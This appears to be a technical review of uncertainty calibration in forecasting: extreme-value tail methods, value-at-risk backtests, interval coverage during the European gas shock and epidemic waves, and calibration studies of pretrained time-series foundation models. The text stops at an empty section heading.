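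$$P(Y>x\mid Y>u)\approx\left(1+\gamma\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a scale and $\gamma$ a shape. A positive $\gamma$ gives a power-law tail with index $1/\gamma$, zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative $\gamma$ gives a tail that ends at a finite value. If a share $\tau_0$ of the data lies below the threshold, the quantile at a higher level $\tau$ is

$$Q(\tau)\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left\{\left(\frac{1-\tau_0}{1-\tau}\right)^{\gamma}-1\right\}$$

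For example, suppose that 5% of 1,000 days of data exceed a threshold of 1.36, with $\sigma=0.6$ and $\gamma=1/3$. One day in 10,000 would then exceed about 14, although the largest value in 1,000 such days would typically be around 6.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, apply this formula to a forecasting model's past errors. Ordinary conformal prediction needs at least 999 past errors for a 99.9% interval, and with fewer the interval is infinitely wide. The Pareto extrapolation gives a finite interval, but the estimated quantile can be too low in finite samples, so they use the upper end of a confidence interval for it. For 99.9% coverage, they could take a 99.95% confidence interval for the 99.95% quantile, since $0.9995^2$ is just over 0.999. The coverage guarantee then depends on the confidence interval being right, which is hard to ensure with few data.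 In their one-day-ahead forecasts of river flow, the classical intervals were either uninformative or too narrow, and the Pareto method improved coverage.

Financial risk managers often combine a Pareto tail with a model of changing volatility. In *Dynamic Risk Measurement by EVT Based on Stochastic Volatility Models via MCMC*, Bo and Xiao (2022) divided each day's S&P 500 return by its estimated volatility, fitted the Pareto tail to the residuals, and multiplied the tail quantile by the next day's predicted volatility. This gives the value-at-risk, the loss that should be exceeded only with a stated probability. They estimated the models on data from 2011–2016 and tested them on 1,000 days from 2017 to 2020.

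At the 95% level, 50 losses should have exceeded the limit. The four models with Pareto tails had between 38 and 59, all within the range expected by chance. The plain quantile of the previous 252 days had 68, which was too many. But GARCH, a standard volatility model, had 54 without the Pareto tail and 59 with it, so adding the tail didn't help GARCH. The test is also weak evidence about extrapolation, because the fitted tails start at 2.1 to 2.4 standard deviations, beyond the Gaussian 95% quantile of 1.64.

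All the methods failed a joint test of whether breaches had the right frequency and were independent. Breaches came in clusters, which Bo and Xiao attribute to the market collapse of 2020. For the model with 38 breaches, the evidence of clustering is weaker than their table indicates, since its independence statistic of 3.41 is below the usual cut-off of 3.84. A heavier tail can correct the number of breaches over a long period without preventing clusters.

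### Jump models

A jump-diffusion model represents large moves as separate events. In the neural version by Wang and Rachev (2025), in *Neural Lévy SDE for State-Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting*, the return over the next day or week is

$$\Delta Y=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon+\sum_{k=1}^{K}Z_k,\qquad K\sim\text{Poisson}(\lambda)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, $K$ is the number of jumps and $Z_k$ are their sizes. A network predicts $\mu$, $\sigma$, the jump rate $\lambda$ and the distribution of jump sizes from recent returns, trading volume and measures of how disordered the series has been. It can therefore raise the probability of a jump when markets become unstable, whereas classical jump models keep it constant. The jump sizes follow a mixture of two Gaussians or a double exponential distribution, so for any given state the tail is still lighter than a power law.

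During training, $\sigma$ can absorb the jumps, which makes ordinary days look too volatile. To separate the two, Wang and Rachev use five-minute returns to compare the realised variance, which includes jumps, with the bipower variation, which largely excludes them. Days with a small gap between these measures count mainly towards $\sigma$, and days with a large gap count more towards the jumps.

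On 500 US stocks from 2020 to 2024, the model's CRPS was 2% better than the best competitor's for daily returns and 14% better for weekly ones. But a formal calibration test rejected every model, including this one, whose right tail was slightly too thin. With 143,016 daily forecasts, the test can detect small faults. Clipping extreme returns at the 1% level during data preparation is a more serious limitation, because it removed much of the evidence about the tail.

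The risk backtest failed in the opposite direction. Over 140 weeks, about seven losses should have exceeded the 95% value-at-risk, but none did. With correct coverage, the probability of seeing no breaches is less than 0.1%. The limits came from the past returns of a trading strategy based on the model, not from the model's predicted distributions, and the strategy often moved into cash. Wang and Rachev attribute the excess caution to the strategy's trading rules. The same network without jumps also had no breaches, so the backtest provides no evidence for or against the jump component.

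### Few extremes, and tails that move

All these remedies must estimate the tail from the few observations in it. In large samples, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the Pareto shape from $k$ exceedances has a standard error of about $(1+\gamma)/\sqrt{k}$. In the example with 50 exceedances and $\gamma=1/3$, the standard error is 0.19, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.7. A shape of zero means an exponential tail, while 0.7 implies infinite variance. Across that interval, with the scale held fixed, the value exceeded once in 10,000 days ranges from 5 to 67.

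Lowering the threshold adds observations, but they come from a part of the distribution where the Pareto approximation is worse. Engelke and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance, and Bo and Xiao note that there is no uniform method for choosing the threshold. The estimated shape also depends on the volatility model. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.74 across Bo and Xiao's fits to the same stock index, equivalent to tail indices of 2.8 and 1.3. If each threshold cuts off 1% of days, the one-in-10,000 loss is 3.0 standard deviations under the fit with the lightest tail and 8.3 under the fit with the heaviest. The first estimate is below even the Gaussian value of 3.7.

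Collecting more data takes years, during which the tail may change. If a break triples the scale of a series with tail index 3, the series becomes about $3^3=27$ times as likely to exceed any distant threshold. If the index falls from 3 to 2, the share of exceedances that are more than ten times the threshold rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A forecaster can shorten the window or, as Pasche and colleagues propose, give recent errors more weight, but either choice reduces the effective number of extremes.

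A heavy-tailed model gives some protection at very high confidence levels. If the standard deviation triples, the Student-t model's 99.9% interval of ±7.46 still covers 97.7% of outcomes. But its 90% interval covers only 51%, not much better than the 42% in the earlier Gaussian example.

### Average scores hardly register the tail

Forecasters might hope to find the right tail by comparing models on a proper score. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that this can't work reliably. Let $G$ be the true distribution and $F$ one with a heavier tail, and mix a small share $\lambda$ of $F$ into $G$. However small $\lambda$ is, the mixture $F_\lambda$ has the tail index of $F$, because the heavier component eventually dominates. Write $\bar S(A,B)$ for the expected score of forecast $A$ when outcomes follow $B$. For any proper score with finite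 expectations,

$$\bar S(F_\lambda,G)-\bar S(G,G)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big(\bar S(G,F)-\bar S(F,F)\big)$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $\lambda$ does, so a forecast with the wrong tail index can have a score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

A forecast's tail probabilities can change greatly with almost no effect on its CRPS. If outcomes are standard Gaussian, mixing 1% of the scaled Student-t distribution into the perfect forecast raises its expected CRPS of 0.56 by only about one millionth, but raises the forecast probability of a five-standard-deviation move from 1 in 1.7 million to 1 in 30,000.

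Scores that put more weight on large outcomes have the same limitation. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, prove that using several scores together doesn't avoid it either, and that a forecast can pass ordinary calibration checks while its tail is wrong. Users mostly need a high quantile, not the tail index, and Brehmer and Strokorb's result still allows a quantile to be scored with the pinball loss. But it takes some 25 exceedances, or 100 years of trading days, to estimate how often outcomes exceed a 99.9% quantile to within about 20%. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about sample size in its discussion of limitations.

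Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly by choosing a threshold and testing whether outcomes exceed it as often as the forecasts imply, and whether the size of the excesses follows the predicted distribution. Both checks are necessary because a forecaster can be right about how often floods occur but wrong about how high they rise. The threshold has to be high enough to represent the tail but low enough to leave sufficient data, so having few extremes is still a problem.

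Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) show in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that the problem arises in practice. They trained the same network 100 times on the CRPS to forecast wind speeds at 124 British weather stations, changing only the random elements of training. The networks had nearly equal CRPS and were well calibrated overall, but above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5% of wind speeds, some were reasonably calibrated and others severely miscalibrated. More flexible models, which assume no particular distribution, were miscalibrated in the tail in all 100 runs.

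### What a heavier tail costs in calm periods

A heavy tail often comes from mixing calm and turbulent days, as in the earlier example of a fixed interval. In Allen and colleagues' version, each day's outcome has a light-tailed exponential distribution whose mean varies from day to day. The long-run distribution is then generalised Pareto, here with shape 1/4, and a forecaster who always forecasts this distribution is calibrated.

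The heavy-tailed forecaster gives the same 99% limit, 8.6, every day. On a calm day with mean 0.5, the correct limit is 2.3, so a user who holds reserves up to the forecast limit holds nearly four times as much as necessary. On a turbulent day with mean 2.5, the correct limit is 11.5, and outcomes exceed the forecast limit 3.1% of the time instead of 1%. When calm and turbulent days can be predicted, modeling the changing spread first and using a heavy tail only for what remains is better.

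Heavier tails don't widen every interval, however. If outcomes on calm days are Gaussian and the model issues a Student-t with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, its 99.9% interval is 2.3 times as wide as it should be, but its 90% interval is too narrow and covers only 83% of outcomes.

Wessel and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training loss. In a simple model that predicts a truncated Gaussian, the penalty improved tail calibration by 65% but worsened overall calibration by 187% and the CRPS by 4.8%. Overall calibration had been good to begin with, so in absolute terms it worsened by less than tail calibration improved. A truncated Gaussian has no separate parameter for its tail, so widening the tail also stretches the middle. For the neural networks, adding a version of the CRPS restricted to high wind speeds instead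 improved tail calibration by 49% on average and worsened the ordinary CRPS by only 0.1%.

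## How badly have forecasts missed at real breaks?

In the earlier example, tripling the standard deviation cut the coverage of a 90% interval to 42%. Coverage at real breaks has been both higher and lower than that. The best-documented cases come from European gas prices, epidemics and stock markets, and each involves only a few breaks.

### The European gas shock

Gas prices in Europe were fairly stable until mid-2021, when the Russian supplier Gazprom cut deliveries in the months before the war in Ukraine. Schlueter and colleagues studied 3,123 daily prices of the Dutch front-month contract, for gas delivered in the following month. The standard deviation of daily price changes rose about 25-fold, from 0.45 euros per megawatt-hour before July 2021 to 11.54 afterwards.

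Schlueter and colleagues tested 90% intervals on 165 trading days from June 2021 to January 2022, and on 60 calmer days from October 2022 to January 2023. ARMA-APARCH is a linear model whose volatility rises after large price changes, and the copula model describes how consecutive prices depend on each other. The neural networks were a small feedforward network, a convolutional network and an LSTM, which carries a memory from one day to the next. They were refitted every ten days. All three were trained on the pinball loss, and the feedforward and convolutional networks were then retrained on a loss that penalises coverage below the target.

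| Model | Coverage in shock | Width (euros) | Interval score | Coverage after shock | Width (euros) | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA-APARCH | 84% | 14.8 | 27.0 | 88% | 27.1 | 42.3 |
| Copula | 58% | 10.7 | 36.7 | 83% | 25.1 | 38.6 |
| Small network, pinball loss | 84% | 19.1 | 33.4 | 89% | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| Small network, coverage penalty | 91% | 22.1 | 30.3 | 98% | 61.6 | 64.5 |
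| Convolutional, pinball loss | 63% | 11.6 | 40.2 | 90% | 35.0 | 51.3 |
| Convolutional, coverage penalty | 88% | 27.8 | 49.4 | 86% | 37.6 | 52.4 |
| LSTM, pinball loss | 27% | 15.8 | 262.6 | 90% | 36.2 | 48.2 |

The LSTM's intervals covered only 27% of prices during the shock, although they were slightly wider than those of ARMA-APARCH, which covered 84%. The LSTM's intervals were often too low. Its pinball loss was 1.3 at the 5% quantile but 11.8 at the 95% quantile, which implies that prices exceeded the top of the interval by about 12 euros on average, counting days when they stayed below it as zero. Schlueter and colleagues suspect that training often got stuck and that the network's long memory made it slow to adjust to the break. When they added a rough copy of the price peak from the test data to the training data, the LSTM did about as well as the other networks. No forecaster could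 have done this at the time, but it suggests that the LSTM performed poorly when prices rose above those in its training data.

The copula model and the convolutional network with the pinball loss failed in the more familiar way. Their intervals were too narrow, at only 11 or 12 euros wide. Penalising low coverage raised the convolutional network's coverage from 63% to 88%, but more than doubled the width of its intervals and worsened its interval score. The small network with the same penalty was the only model to reach 90% coverage. Schlueter and colleagues rank it first for that reason, but its intervals were about 50% wider than those of ARMA-APARCH, which had the best interval score.

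After the shock, every model's intervals were wider than during it, up to three times as wide. Schlueter and colleagues conclude that the models had learned from the shock and overestimated the variance. Coverage clearly supports this only for the small network with the penalty, whose 62-euro-wide intervals covered 98% of prices. The other models covered between 83% and 90%, so their intervals were not too wide on average, though they may have been too narrow on some days and too wide on others.

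All these numbers come from one contract and one shock. If the 165 days were independent, a calibrated model's coverage would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance can't explain coverage of 27% or 63%, but it might explain some of the gap between 84% and 91%. The real uncertainty is larger because errors on neighbouring days are correlated.

The shock spread to electricity. *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) dates breaks in forecast accuracy for European wholesale prices and places those for two US trading hubs in 2021. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control of Charging Energy Hubs with Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies one method to electricity prices, solar output and vehicle charging over the same 280 days. Towards the end of 2021, the 90% intervals for electricity prices lost coverage, while those for solar output and vehicle charging kept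 theirs. This makes a fault in the method less likely, and the paper attributes the loss to a regime change caused by gas prices.

### Epidemic waves

Epidemics change regime repeatedly, as new variants, restrictions and changes in behaviour speed up or reverse the growth in cases. They provide unusually good evidence because forecasting teams have submitted their predictions to public archives in real time. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, for one to four weeks ahead. About 9.4 million of these were for individual counties, whose cases tend to rise and fall together, so the evidence amounts to a few national waves over 17 months rather than millions of separate tests.

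The 95% intervals of COVID-19 case forecasts contained fewer than half of the reported counts during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the teams' combined forecast covered fewer than half of the states' case counts one week ahead. After similar failures in later waves, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, case counts in most places fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

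Lopez and colleagues compared the teams with a naive baseline that predicts no change from last week and takes its spread from past weekly changes. They scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, twice the average pinball loss over the submitted quantiles. At state level, only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline, although according to the abstract most forecasts did. Even when cases were rising or falling and "no change" was a poor forecast, the baseline beat most teams because its intervals were wider. Many teams also reacted late to a change in trend, and forecasts of a probable increase were more common for peak weeks than for weeks of growth.

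Forecasters who notice their intervals are too narrow can widen them, but it is hard to know by how much. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) examined four models' forecasts of daily deaths in New York during the first wave of COVID-19. One model came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation and influenced early decisions on intensive-care beds. Its 95% intervals missed 46% of outcomes in late March 2020. The institute then widened them greatly, but they still missed 26%. In May it narrowed them again, and misses rose to 47%. Sources of death counts disagreed, so some of these misses may reflect reporting delays.

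Influenza forecasts had the same problem. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) evaluates forecasts of weekly hospital admissions across the US. The combined forecast's 95% intervals for one week ahead covered 86% of outcomes over the 2022–23 season, but only 29% in the worst week, in November 2022, because admissions rose unusually early and fast. For four weeks ahead, coverage in the worst week was 15%. In the milder 2021–22 season, the lowest weekly coverage was 75% for one week ahead and 62% for four weeks ahead. A lack of historical data may also have contributed to the low coverage, since hospitals were not required to report these admissions until February 2022.

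Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) fixed the evaluation rules for *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* before the second wave, so they couldn't choose a favourable test afterwards. Thirteen teams submitted forecasts over ten weeks in autumn 2020. Most intervals covered too few outcomes, especially for cases two weeks ahead. When growth in Germany slowed in early November, after a partial lockdown and a change in testing rules, many models kept forecasting rapid growth.

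For German cases two weeks ahead, the 95% intervals of one model, based on regional reproduction numbers, covered two of nine outcomes, far too few to be explained by chance. The median of all the models covered seven, and a naive baseline covered six. Nine outcomes are too few to distinguish the median from the baseline, and perfectly calibrated intervals would cover seven or fewer about 7% of the time.

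### Ensembles that trust recent winners

Combining several models into an ensemble usually makes forecasts more reliable, and it seems sensible to give more weight to models that have recently done well. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested this on the US forecasts. They computed each model's score relative to the baseline, $r_m$, over the previous 12 weeks, and gave it the weight

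$$w_m=\frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta r_j}}$$

With $\theta=0$ all models count equally, and a larger $\theta$ gives more weight to models with better (lower) scores. Each week, Ray and colleagues chose the $\theta$ that would have given the best ensemble over the same 12 weeks.

The weights respond slowly when a good model starts forecasting badly. Suppose model A has scored 0.6 every week, model B has scored 1.2, and $\theta$ is 4. Model A then has 92% of the weight. If A's score jumps to 2.4 for three weeks, its 12-week average rises to only 1.05. It still has 65% of the weight, although it has been twice as bad as B since the change. In practice the delay is longer, because nobody can score a four-week forecast until four weeks have passed.

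In both large waves of the test period, the weighted ensemble began to give more weight to a model just as that model's performance dropped. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It then predicted continued growth as the wave subsided and had the worst score a few weeks later. In January 2022, JHUAPL-Bucky predicted the rise of Omicron and then overshot the peak.

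Weighting improved forecasts of both cases and deaths while Ray and colleagues were developing the method, up to April 2021. From May 2021 to March 2022, it still improved death forecasts but made case forecasts worse than an equally weighted median. Deaths are easier to forecast because cases rise first. The models with the best record on deaths could often anticipate a change in trend, whereas the best models for cases often just extended the recent trend.

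In a retrospective test by Ray and colleagues, capping any one model's weight at 20% to 30% greatly improved the case forecasts, mostly near the peaks, though tighter caps slightly reduced the coverage of the 95% intervals. In European data, weighting worsened forecasts of both cases and deaths, possibly because many teams covered only a few countries. Bracher and colleagues found no systematic benefit from weighting in Germany and Poland.

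*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* reports better results for more recent influenza seasons, from 2022 to 2025. In 2023–24, most weighted ensembles scored better than the unweighted one, by up to 9% nationally, and at state level all the weighted ensembles had coverage closer to 95%. One that weighted models by their performance over the previous six weeks also came closer to actual admissions during the autumn rise. Weighting by past performance can therefore work while admissions are growing, if the models that did well before continue to do well.

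Even an equally weighted ensemble can be overconfident when its members are, because of how it combines their forecasts. If one model gives an interval of 100 to 120 cases and another gives 200 to 220, averaging the endpoints gives 150 to 170, which is as narrow as either interval despite the models' disagreement. Treating the two forecasts as equally likely would give roughly 100 to 220. The US ensembles combined forecasts one quantile at a time, as in the first calculation. Ray and colleagues note that mixing the distributions would widen the intervals when models disagree, but would also let a single absurd forecast distort the result.

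### Value-at-risk from 2020 to 2024

Banks check value-at-risk by counting breaches, which should occur on 5% of days at the 95% level. *Bayesian Modeling for Uncertainty Management in Financial Risk Forecasting and Compliance* (Al Mamun, Devnath and colleagues, 2025) counted breaches for the S&P 500 over 1,257 days from January 2020 to December 2024, a period that includes the COVID-19 crash.

| Model | Breaches (63 expected) | Share of days |
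|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 68 | 5.4% |
| Dynamic linear model | 75 | 6.0% |
| GARCH with Student-t errors | 130 | 10.3% |

Here the LSTM, a neural network, did best, and the classical volatility model had twice as many breaches as it should have. The dynamic linear model, which updates its estimates every day, had breaches that came in clusters, while tests found no significant clustering for the LSTM.

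This is weaker evidence for learned models than it appears. The LSTM predicts only the mean return, and its risk limit comes from resampling past errors. Since daily returns are almost unpredictable, the limit probably differs little from a quantile of past returns, and the network has not learned how risk changes from day to day. The GARCH result is also odd, because GARCH came close to the target in Bo and Xiao's test on the same index. The 130 breaches may reflect how Al Mamun and colleagues fitted the model more than a weakness of GARCH.

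A five-year total can also hide a failure during the crash. For example, if 15 of the LSTM's 68 breaches had fallen on the 20 worst days, its breach rate would have been 75% on those days and 4.3% on the other 1,237, but still 5.4% overall. *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar effect in real data, though not at a break. Its best model's 80% intervals covered 81% of electricity prices overall, but only 64% of the 464 lowest. Wang and Rachev report that a version of their network without jumps underestimated tail risk, particularly during the COVID-19 crisis.

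Other comparisons are mixed. *Bridging Econometrics and AI* (2025) compares GARCH with a convolutional network and a system trained by reinforcement learning. At the 95% level, they had 73, 72 and 52 breaches respectively in one sample, and 64, 47 and 52 in another. In a 99% test, however, the convolutional network had 25 breaches and GARCH had 19. The paper treats the significantly lower count for reinforcement learning as an advantage, but fewer breaches are better only while the count is above its target, since a limit set high enough would never be breached.

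A network's design can matter as much as the choice between a network and a classical model. *Risk forecasting using Long Short-Term Memory Mixture Density Networks* (2025) used three LSTM designs to forecast the 99% value-at-risk of the FTSE 100, a British stock index, in 2017 and 2018. Losses exceeded the forecasts on 0%, 0.4% and 1.4% of days, against 1.4% for the classical GARCH model. Those years were calm and only about five breaches were expected, so the differences are weak evidence of how the designs would handle a break.

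### Did learned models do worse than simple ones?

On one measure, the interval score, no neural network beat ARMA-APARCH at forecasting Dutch gas prices, either during the shock or after it. Schlueter and colleagues point out that ARMA-APARCH has few parameters and needs little data, so it can adjust quickly, while a large network has too few observations from the new regime to learn from. The result may not hold for other statistical models, because ARMA-APARCH is a strong classical model designed for changing volatility, and the copula model, which is also statistical, did badly in the shock.

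The influenza archive allows a broader comparison because Mathis and colleagues labelled each model by type. Mechanistic models simulate how infections spread, while statistical and machine-learning models use patterns in past data. The table shows some entries for 2022–23, averaged over all weeks and horizons. A relative score below 1 means the model did better than the naive baseline.

| Model | Type | Coverage of 95% interval | Relative score |
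|---|---|---|---|
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | Mechanistic | 78% | 0.61 |
| CMU-TimeSeries | Statistical | 87% | 0.67 |
| MIGHTE-Nsemble | Ensemble with machine learning | 82% | 0.73 |
| VTSanghani-ExogModel | Machine learning | 61% | 0.98 |
| Naive baseline | No change from last week | 74% | 1.00 |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | Mechanistic | 80% | 1.88 |

The only entry labelled purely as machine learning had lower coverage than the baseline but a slightly better score. One model can't represent a whole class, and the two mechanistic models in the table are at opposite ends of the ranking. The labels are also unreliable. Mathis and colleagues list UNC_IDD-InfluPaint as statistical, but it is a generative diffusion network. Its intervals covered 75% of outcomes that season, and its relative score was 1.05. According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, an early version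 joined observed and generated weeks badly, which harmed its calibration. An improved version was among the top models in 2024–25.

In the 2021–22 season, an ensemble based on random forests, which average many decision trees, covered 95% of outcomes, against 83% for the baseline. Machine learning also produced the best COVID-19 case forecasts. LNQ-ens1 combined three machine-learning models, using weights its team adjusted by hand each week. It was the only entry in Lopez and colleagues' evaluation with at least 90% coverage at national, state and county level. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so LNQ-ens1 was never tested on Delta or Omicron.

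Human judgment did well at several turning points. From October 2022 to January 2023, the only influenza entry with coverage above 80% was based on people's predictions, although it had too few forecasts to be included in the full-season ranking. In Germany, a forecast that averaged expert and volunteer predictions was among those that adapted quickly when growth in COVID-19 cases slowed in November 2020. People can take a new lockdown into account before it affects case numbers.

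Learned models can also benefit from early information. *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* (Osthus, Murph and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on simulated epidemics and real data from other diseases, then tested them on US COVID-19 cases from June 2020 to December 2022. All eight versions had weighted interval scores 23% to 37% better than a no-change baseline, and several beat the official ensemble. The test was retrospective, and Bracher and colleagues warn that such tests often make forecasts look too good.

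The transformers were still overconfident. Coverage was close to the nominal level one week ahead but fell further below it at each longer horizon. Some versions received separate case counts for each variant of the virus, which can reveal a new variant's growth before total cases rise. At the peak of the Omicron wave in New Mexico, these versions correctly forecast a steep fall, while those that received only total cases forecast a flat line or a slight decline.

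## Do large pretrained forecasters have the same problem?

A pretrained forecaster learns from a very large collection of time series from many fields, then forecasts a new series from its recent values without further training. This might prevent overconfidence, because the training data contain many breaks and most current models learn whole distributions rather than point values. In ordinary conditions, the best of these models are fairly well calibrated on average. There is much less evidence about their coverage after a break, because studies of changing conditions have mostly measured point errors.

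### Four kinds of output

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* sorts the models by what the network produces.

| Output | How it gives a distribution | Training loss | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density parameters | A formula, such as a Student-t or a mixture | Negative log-likelihood | Lag-Llama, Moirai 1, Toto 1.0 |
| Binned values | A probability for each of many small ranges | Cross-entropy (log-likelihood for bins) | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS |
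| Quantiles | Values at fixed levels, often 10% to 90% | Pinball loss | Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0, TiRex, YingLong |
| Sampled paths | Many simulated futures, whose spread gives the quantiles | Flow matching or diffusion, which teach a network to turn noise into plausible futures | Sundial, TimeDiT |

A model's output format limits how it can represent extremes. A model that gives only the 10% to 90% quantiles has no 99% interval unless the user extrapolates. With 100 sampled paths, the 1% quantile depends on the lowest one or two. Chronos-T5 distributes its probability over 4,096 bins and assigns none to values outside them.

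The choice of output distribution seems to matter less for the middle of the forecast distribution. Adler and colleagues kept five pretrained networks fixed and trained new output layers for each on the same data. Quantile, Student-t and mixture outputs had very similar calibration errors, but Gaussian outputs were consistently underconfident. Heavy tails would explain the underconfidence. In the earlier Student-t example, the Gaussian's 80% interval would cover 89% of outcomes.

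### Two studies, two verdicts

In their main comparison, Adler and colleagues tested Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong on reviews, shop sales, blood glucose, heart rate, New York crime and US patents, up to 64 steps ahead. On every dataset except patents, the pretrained models had probabilistic calibration errors between 0.012 and 0.077. The signed errors, which are positive when intervals cover too few outcomes, ranged from −0.06 to 0.11, with no consistent direction. Adler and colleagues conclude that pretrained forecasters are not systematically overconfident.

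They also conclude that these models are better calibrated than ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset. The comparison with ARIMA is doubtful because its intervals were twice as wide as the true ones on synthetic Gaussian noise, where it should be almost perfectly calibrated. This suggests that the baseline was set up incorrectly.

Every model was overconfident on patents. YingLong was the worst of the pretrained models. Its 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals covered 30% of outcomes on average, when they should have covered 50%. N-BEATS, which is not pretrained, covered 18%.

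Long forecasts were also overconfident when the model built them in blocks. Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM normally forecast one block, add the median or mean to the input as if it had been observed, and then forecast the next block. This discards the uncertainty accumulated so far. For example, if a series is a random walk with daily steps of standard deviation 1, the correct standard deviation 256 days ahead is 16. A model that starts afresh every 64 days would give 8, and its 90% interval would contain only 59% of outcomes.

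Adler and colleagues tested two better methods on forecasts of 256 steps. Moirai 2.0 continues from a separate copy of the input for each quantile, and Toto continues from many randomly sampled paths. Sampled paths gave better calibration, but both methods produced overconfident forecasts, especially when the blocks were short. TiRex and YingLong, which don't feed their forecasts back in as input, were not clearly overconfident or underconfident.

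*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* reaches a less favourable verdict. It covers 14 models on 55 dataset configurations, which combine datasets with sampling frequencies, and finds widespread miscalibration that the usual error measure partly hides. The study computes a series of stricter errors. Let $p_h(\tau)$ be the share of outcomes $h$ steps ahead that fall below the predicted $\tau$-quantile. The pooled error averages over all $H$ steps before taking the absolute value, and the per-step error averages afterwards:

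$$\text{PCE}_{\text{pool}}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{\tau\in Q}\left|\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}p_h(\tau)-\tau\right|,\qquad \text{PCE}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{|Q|H}\sum_{\tau\in Q}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|p_h(\tau)-\tau\right|$$

Suppose 95% of outcomes fall below the predicted 90% quantile one step ahead, and 85% two steps ahead. The pooled share is 90%, so the pooled error at this level is zero, but the per-step error is 0.05.

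The conditional error also separates forecasts by the value of the predicted quantile $\hat q_{h,\tau}$:

$$\text{QCE}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{|Q|H}\sum_{\tau\in Q}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\Big|P\big(Y_h\le\hat q_{h,\tau}\mid\hat q_{h,\tau}\big)-\tau\Big|$$

If 100% of outcomes fall below the 90% quantile when that quantile is low, but only 80% do when it is high, the average can be the correct 90% at every step even though the conditional error is 0.10. The absolute value of an average never exceeds the average of the absolute values, so each error is at least as large as the one before. The largest error is the conditional error at the worst step.

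| Model | Pooled | Per step | Conditional | Conditional, worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.180 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.184 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 | 0.188 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 | 0.190 |
| Chronos-T5 (base) | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.216 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 | 0.263 |

Part of the increase comes from estimation noise, since even a perfect forecaster would have a positive conditional error in a finite sample. For TiRex, noise accounts for about half of the increase from the per-step to the conditional error. The rest seems to be real. Across models and datasets, the difference between the per-step and conditional errors was statistically significant in 65% of the cases the study could test, and the difference between the pooled and per-step errors was significant in 82%.

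Some of the hidden errors were large. A small version of Moirai had a pooled error of only 0.008 on hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, but its coverage was wrong by up to 38 percentage points at some times of day. When the same model predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When a small Chronos-T5 predicted congestion in Seattle, 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile. In both cases, outcomes tended to be closer to normal than the forecasts.

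These errors are unsigned, so a high value could mean either overconfidence or underconfidence. Sundial was clearly overconfident, because its 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes. Its tail errors also imply that about one outcome in seven exceeded the 99% quantile, instead of one in 100. Drawing 500 paths instead of 100 hardly changed its calibration errors. Chronos-2 and the base version of Moirai had errors of about one percentage point at the 99% quantile, which is small compared with Sundial's but as large as the 1% probability they were estimating.

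The two verdicts are compatible. Both studies tested TiRex and the base version of Chronos-Bolt, and their results are nearly the same on the measure they share. Averaged over the six datasets of Adler and colleagues, including patents, the two models' pooled errors are 0.056 and 0.058, compared with 0.050 and 0.051 in the table. Adler and colleagues tested whether errors fall in one direction on average. For these models they mostly don't, but errors remain under the larger study's measure, which doesn't let them cancel. The larger study also includes Sundial and Chronos-T5, the worst-calibrated models in the table, which Adler and colleagues did not test.

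Neither study measures coverage after a break. Adler and colleagues test on review data from February 2020 to June 2021, which include the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. But their result averages over about 360,000 forecasts, so a few weeks of poor coverage would hardly affect it. Adler and colleagues leave the effect of changing conditions to future work.

### What normalising the window absorbs

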